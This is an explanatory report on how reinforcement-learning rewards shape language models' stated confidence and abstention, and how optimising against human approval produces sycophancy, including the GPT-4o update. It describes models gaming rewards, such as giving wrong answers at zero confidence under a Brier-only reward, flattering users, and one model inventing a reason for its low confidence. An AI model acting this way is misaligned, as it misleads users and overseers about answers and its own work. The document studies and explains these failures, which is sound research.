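To find out why reasoning improved calibration, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. Removing the passages where it considered alternatives or changed course raised its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing the passage where it explicitly assessed its confidence raised the error only to 0.063. They also showed GLM-4, a non-reasoning model, three examples of exploratory reasoning, and its error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training.

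This looks like shared effort, because a model that weighs a rival answer may correct a mistake and also gets evidence of how close the two answers were. But more text alone is not enough, since making the models continue after they had finished did not reliably improve calibration.

The result also depends on how the models report their confidence. When they had to give a number instead of choosing a range, two of the three reasoning models in the table had a larger calibration error on NonambigQA than their non-reasoning counterparts, though all three were still better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Because the paired models differ in training data and methods, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a correctness reward.

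### What a correctness reward does to stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the same model with different rewards. They used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions. One version earned a reward only for correct answers in the required format. Another also earned a reward for calibration, using a formula explained below.

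They tested each version with and without an instruction to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The last column shows the average across six datasets on other subjects.

| Training reward | Analysis before confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | Yes | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
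| Correctness | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and calibration | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the correctness reward reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. The trained model was almost completely confident in nearly every answer, so its calibration error was the share of answers it got wrong, 37%. Calibration in such a model free-rides on accuracy, because any gain in accuracy reduces the error by the same amount. But this did not help a reader decide which answers to trust, since the model's discrimination was 0.50.

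Training on HotpotQA barely changed accuracy on the other datasets (53.9%, compared with 53.3% before training), so there was little accuracy gain that could have improved calibration. Calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which Damani and colleagues describe as harm from ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of the rise may come from how they asked for confidence. The prompt told the untrained model to analyse its confidence, while the trained model had to give a number straight after its answer. When the trained model was also told to analyse its uncertainty, its error was 0.39, about the same as before training.

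Repeats with other models also give weaker evidence of harm. After correctness training, the error on other subjects stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through training with its extended reasoning switched off and found a clearer effect. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its reasoning became more accurate. All these models are small, so the size of the effect in leading commercial models is unknown.

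These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues. Exploring alternatives when answering gives a model information about how likely it is to be wrong, but a correctness reward does not reward the model for reporting it. In the table above, asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis reduced its error on HotpotQA and elsewhere, but changing the reward reduced it much more.

The training task may matter as well. Rewarding a model for solving hard mathematics can encourage long reasoning with many checks, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The HotpotQA model trained only on correctness wrote only about 92 tokens per reply. When asked who had won an oceanography award in 2018, it named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 100 and considered no one else. If a task rewards quick answers, training does little to encourage the exploration that would also make the model's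 confidence more accurate.

### Training away "I don't know"

The evidence on abstention is more consistent. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models also refused less and ended at 1% or below, although some had rarely refused to begin with.

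The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals to answer them. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from ordinary correctness training and the second from training that included the unanswerable problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC 23 contains competition problems.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable word problems | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 23 accuracy |
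|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 90%, 88% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 90%, 85% | 57%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 80%, 80% | 57%, 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 83%, 79% | 15%, 12% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, usually with a modest loss of accuracy. The larger losses on AMC 23 are uncertain because it has only 40 problems.

The new reward makes refusal worthwhile only when a question might be unanswerable. Let u be the probability that it is, and p the model's chance of being right if it isn't. Answering has an expected reward of (1 − u)p and refusing has one of u, so refusing is better when p is below u/(1 − u). For a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, u would be 0.1, and it should refuse when p is below 11%. If half the problems were unanswerable, it should always refuse. This helps explain why training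 on a larger share of unanswerable problems did more damage. With half the training problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 25%, compared with 36% with none. If the model can tell that a question has an answer, u is zero and even a blind guess has a higher expected reward than refusing.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also went from refusing 9% of unanswerable factual questions to 99%, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a broader awareness of what the model doesn't know. However, all their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse most factual questions, answerable or not, would also score 99%.

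Other researchers reward "I don't know" even when an answer exists. If abstaining earns a fixed amount between 0 and 1, the model scores best by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below that amount. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

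*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got about 18 right and 27 wrong, which is slightly fewer right than before but far fewer wrong. With this reward alone, abstaining would be the best choice whenever the model wasn't certain, so something else in the training must have kept it answering.

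A fixed reward for abstention also imposes one confidence threshold on every user. The bakery owner might want an answer only when the model is more than 75% confident, while someone looking for ideas might be happy with 20%. If the model reported a calibrated confidence with each answer, users could set their own thresholds.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

To reward calibration, Damani and colleagues used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let q be the stated confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is (q − a)², so lower is better. If the true probability of being right is p, the average score is

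p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

The training reward was a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the model's stated confidence, and (q − a)² is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

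Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model can score perfectly by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards reporting the true probability, but its penalties have no upper limit. When it is combined with the correctness reward, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt if the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a small prediction game with five options, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time, while a model trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic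 version did not fail this way, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

The Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.21 on other subjects. Discrimination on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

Much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from learning a realistic general level of confidence. The model's average Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would score 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, so only the last 0.03 required distinguishing questions it was likely to get right from those it wasn't. The model did this better on questions with paragraphs removed, which differ more in how answerable they are. It scored 0.19 there, while constant confidence would have scored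 0.25.

On the kinds of question used in training, accuracy was lower with the Brier term in all four direct comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points, well within the sampling error of each. On other subjects, accuracy with the Brier term was 2.3 points higher after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, reports that existing methods of improving calibration reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

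The formula suggests one way this could happen. With a correctness reward alone, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward. With the Brier term included, and if the model reports its confidence honestly, the same improvement adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The combined reward therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

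Better confidence estimates can also improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. This weighted vote produced more right answers than an ordinary majority vote.

### What the new score missed

Calibration remained uneven outside the training subject. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model trained with the Brier term on HotpotQA got 12% right and had a calibration error of 0.34. On the much easier CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right but still had an error of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, because only 9% of the answers were wrong, so the model was mostly underconfident. The model trained only on correctness had an error of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because it usually reported near-certainty, which suits an easy test. The Brier-trained model could also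 give high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly.

The method helped Qwen3-8B less, reducing its error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a limitation that could be part of the reason. In this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidence values it states in its own attempts. If it nearly always states 95%, it rarely tries 40%, so it has little chance to learn that 40% would have scored higher.

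The reward did not depend on whether the model's explanation for its confidence was accurate. On the question about the oceanography award, the Brier-trained model also named the wrong person, but with a confidence of 0.25. Its analysis said that the society's website and other reliable sources did not identify the winner, although the model had only said that it would need to look there. The low confidence was useful to a reader, but the model had invented the reason for it.

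The explanations also made replies less concise, increasing their length on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249. Without the explanations, the Brier-trained model used only 113 tokens and kept much of the calibration gain, with an error of 0.09. A provider could avoid most of the extra length this way, but the reader would get a number with no explanation.

A confidence number may not be enough for the bakery owner. If the assistant attached 60% confidence to its total, she would know to be careful, but not that the doubt came from the fee clause. If it also pointed out the clause's two readings, she could ask the bank which one is right. Pointing them out takes dedicated effort, which neither the correctness reward nor the Brier score gives credit for.

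## Human approval as the measure: a link that can break under training

A program can check the assistant's total and its stated confidence, but it can't easily judge whether the whole reply is helpful. Developers therefore often train the assistant on scores from a reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences between replies. This makes approval the measured quality. If the raters don't redo the interest calculation, accuracy is unmeasured, and it improves only to the extent that accurate replies win more approval.

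In ordinary replies, human approval and quality usually go together. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high reward goes with genuine quality early in training. Stronger optimisation then leads the model to write unusual replies, whose scores depend more on superficial features such as length and politeness. One result is sycophancy, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, often through flattery or agreement, instead of improving their responses.

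### Choosing the highest-rated of many replies

To see how the link can break, suppose the assistant writes three kinds of reply to loan questions. The flattering kind is long, praises the owner's plan and confirms whatever total she had in mind.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Accuracy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Careful | 48% | 70 | 70 |
| Flattering | 2% | 30 | 90 |

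Across all replies, the correlation between rating and accuracy is 0.85, so the rating looks like a good guide to accuracy. The developer now has the assistant write several replies to each question and shows the owner only the highest-rated one, a method called best-of-n sampling.

| Replies to choose from | Average rating | Average accuracy | Flattering replies among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
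| 1 | 55 | 54 | 2% |
| 4 | 70 | 65 | 8% |
| 16 | 76 | 59 | 28% |
| 64 | 85 | 41 | 73% |

Only the number of replies the developer chooses from changes; the raters and the mix of replies stay the same. Choosing from four mostly replaces careless replies with careful ones, which raises both the rating and the accuracy. With 16, nearly every batch contains a careful reply, so the rating can rise further only when a flattering reply turns up. With 25 or more, the owner gets less accurate replies than if the developer had ignored the ratings.

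Random errors in the ratings would not have this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a rating that equals true quality X plus an independent error Z. If both are normally distributed, replies with a rating of x have an average quality of

E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and rating error vary equally, half of each additional rating point reflects better quality, however high the rating. Selecting more strictly for high ratings therefore improves quality by less than the ratings rise, but never lowers it. Quality would fall only if something else were also true, such as replies earning high ratings in ways that make them less accurate.

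Length can produce both patterns. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which therefore gives higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. They had observed such very long answers in other experiments. Alternatively, informative answers may tend to be longer, and a model trained on the resulting ratings can then add words without adding information. In that case, the association between scores does not come from shared effort.

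### How quality rises and then falls

To measure the turn, Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of far more replies than they could afford to have people judge, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

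The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. The researchers measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's probabilities for different replies have moved from their original values. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, or about 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in gold score closely followed

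d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Both formulas describe one average score, so they don't show which qualities improved and which got worse.

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score changes at the rate α − 2βd as d increases. This rate corresponds to the spillover, with optimisation of the rating in place of effort. It starts at α, falls to zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks, and is negative after that. A developer who measured the rate near the start and assumed it would stay constant would predict twice the actual gain at the peak.

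Comparing the model only before and after training can also hide the point where further training starts to do harm. Between d = α/(2β) and d = α/β, the model is still better than the original, but each further step makes it worse. In the loan example, accuracy is higher with 16 replies than with one, so optimising the rating appears to have helped. Only the result with four replies shows that accuracy fell between four and 16. Developers therefore need to check accuracy at several points during training, because the rating rises throughout and can't reveal the decline.

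More rating data and larger reward models both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. A larger language model did not make over-optimisation worse. The 6-billion-parameter model started higher and so gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

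Some training methods use the comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws* had left these methods out, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they over-optimise too. It measured quality by GPT-4's choices between replies and showed that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well. A correction for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Padding is therefore only one way to win approval, and a developer who removes it may leave the others in place.

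### Correlated proxies and a penalty for unfamiliar replies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a correlation that breaks down. A proxy is the reward that developers actually use, and the true reward is what they want. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r, where r is above zero, with the true reward across the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. The base policy could be a language model before it is trained on ratings. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

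The definition excludes rewards that nobody would have thought reasonable, such as one that gives higher scores to wrong answers. But its threshold for harm is lenient, because accuracy has to fall below where it started. In the loan example, choosing from 16 replies makes accuracy 6 points lower than choosing from four, but this isn't reward hacking because accuracy is still above its original 54.

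One case from Laidlaw and colleagues uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds and shorter commutes are correlated. When the cars were trained for speed alone, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved faster but drivers on the ramps were stuck.

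Their remedy is to penalise behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. The reasoning starts by measuring ratings and quality in standard deviations from their original averages. Each reply's rating can then be split into r times its quality plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder u, which is uncorrelated with quality among the original replies. If optimisation raises the average rating by G̃, average quality by G and the average remainder by U, then

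G̃ = rG + √(1 − r²) U.

The danger is that most of the gain in ratings comes from U. However, U can be large only if the new policy favours replies that used to be rare. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures this. For each reply the new policy gives, take the new probability of that reply divided by its original probability, minus 1, and average the results. Since U cannot exceed √χ²,

G ≥ (G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

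Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². In the loan example, with the penalty strength their theorem suggests, the assistant would give careful replies about 91% of the time, flattering ones 9% and careless ones never. Average accuracy would be 66, slightly better than the best result from best-of-n. A developer who had checked the accuracy of a sample of original replies could use the inequality to guarantee a gain of at least 8.8 points before checking any new ones. The actual gain would be 12.2 points.

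Developers more often penalise KL divergence than χ² divergence, and KL grows slowly when a model moves towards very rare replies. If the assistant always gave the flattering reply, KL would be 3.9 and χ² would be 49. If flattering replies had originally been a hundred times rarer, KL would rise only to 8.5, but χ² would rise to 4,999.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on several tasks. For the chatbot, they used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the glucose task, which simulates a diabetes patient, the true reward is based on the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin. The table shows the true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

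| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

For the chatbot, both penalties prevented a large loss and produced a small gain. The difference between them is within the variation between training runs. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best strength they tried for each penalty, judged by a true reward that developers normally can't see. The χ² penalty worked across a wider range of strengths, so its strength needs less precise tuning.

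In the traffic and glucose rows, the χ² penalty applies to how often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there, while the KL penalty applies only to its choice of actions. The difference matters most for glucose, where the effects of slightly smaller insulin doses can add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single message, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

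The theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement, but that bound may be zero or negative, so the penalty can prevent reward hacking without making the model better. The researchers did not train a comparison chatbot on the larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

### When the neglected qualities must fall

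In the loan example, flattery had low accuracy by assumption. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising some qualities must lower the rest. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective covers only some of them. Every attribute uses resources, so reducing one always frees resources to increase another.

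If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further and use the resources to improve one it is rewarded for. This is not necessarily harmful, since the omitted attribute may matter little or its lowest value may be acceptable.

Two further conditions together guarantee harm. Moving far enough from the current state in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The system then eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below a chosen level, which can be as low as one likes if the attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition holds, for example, when the values and resource costs of the attributes simply add up, each attribute's marginal value per unit of resources falls towards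 zero as the attribute grows, and its marginal cost never becomes negligible.

They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four levels can sum to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and wellbeing start at 6.4 each, and none can fall below zero. The total value, which is the sum of the four levels, is then 18.8. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The trade increases total value only while revenue and engagement are lower than diversity and wellbeing.

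This explains why a spillover can turn negative, but the model does not cover every link between qualities. If careful checking improves both accuracy and coherence, making an explanation less coherent does not free any resources for accuracy, so an objective that covers only accuracy does not reward sacrificing coherence. The guarantee applies when a system can gain by separating the measured quality from the unmeasured one. An assistant can do this with approval and accuracy, because it takes less effort to please the owner by agreeing with her wrong total than by working out the right one and explaining why hers is wrong.

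Wang and Huang explain sycophancy and padding as over-investment in qualities that raters reward too heavily. Their model treats the rewards as fixed weights, so it predicts that some qualities will be neglected, but not that training on ratings will improve those qualities at first.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing such a model, an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

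OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

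OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the buttons carry information about quality. But they may separate bad replies from acceptable ones much better than they separate good replies from pleasing ones. In the loan example, too, ratings match accuracy exactly until flattering replies enter the comparison. As a model improves and makes fewer obvious mistakes, agreement with the user can account for more of the remaining difference in approval.

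The checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of tasks, including behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The user trial was a weak check on this problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between replies and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please users would do well on all of these, so good results could not show whether its advice had improved. The expert testers applied a different standard, and some noticed the change. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

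This is strong evidence that a widely used product can win users' approval without giving good advice. It is weaker evidence about how training on approval affects accuracy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account included no figures for accuracy or sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

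### How much of the link developers can keep

Developers can reply that they don't have to optimise until the link breaks. The owner in the loan example gets much better replies if the developer chooses from four candidates and stops there. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence, though they caution that this could depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot results fit this finding, since the KL penalty kept the model out of the harmful region but brought only a modest gain.

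To stop in time, a developer has to know roughly where the harmful region begins. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate this to the amount of rating data. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of quality among possible replies, and p the chance that a given reply is relevant to a given question. If quality is normally distributed, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

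σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K reflects how far the model may move. The other limit exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and provide no information about the rest. The best of m normally distributed values is about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K misses possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing from roughly twice as many replies.

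They tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each one, the researchers found the number of replies, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy alone don't determine the exact formula. But all the results indicate steeply diminishing returns from rating data. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

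Rating new replies can help more than adding ratings of old ones. After selection from 16 replies, 28% of the replies the owner sees are flattering, up from 2%. If the developer collects ratings of these replies, and the raters check the totals, the reward model gets many more examples of flattering replies with wrong answers. It can then learn to score them low, so that selection favours careful replies again.

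Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the training into two stages raises the gain by 69% at the distance where a single stage would peak. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the stages become very short. Fresh ratings don't change the ordinary rating noise that lowers α.

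Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion about objectives. A designer who cannot list everything she cares about can start with the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, let the system improve those for a while, and then revise the list. In the recommendation example, she would include revenue and engagement at first and reconsider once all four attributes reached 5. They prove that this produces steady improvement until the most valuable attributes matter equally. The proof assumes that the system changes the world slowly relative to her revisions and does not waste resources. If the system could waste resources, it could destroy much diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

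Frequent revision helps only if the reviser can see the damage. A flattering reply may get a high rating because the reward model has wrongly predicted how people would rate it, or because people really do prefer it. Fresh ratings correct only the first error, since people who prefer flattery will rate it highly again. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments cover only the first error, because the gold model is right by definition. Aouad and colleagues define true quality in the same way, so their advice about how far to optimise applies to errors in learning from raters, not to the raters' own errors. Wang and colleagues add that reward models and language models often adapt to each other during repeated training in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

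The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update came from real users, so more of the same feedback would probably not have fixed the sycophancy. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials looked good.
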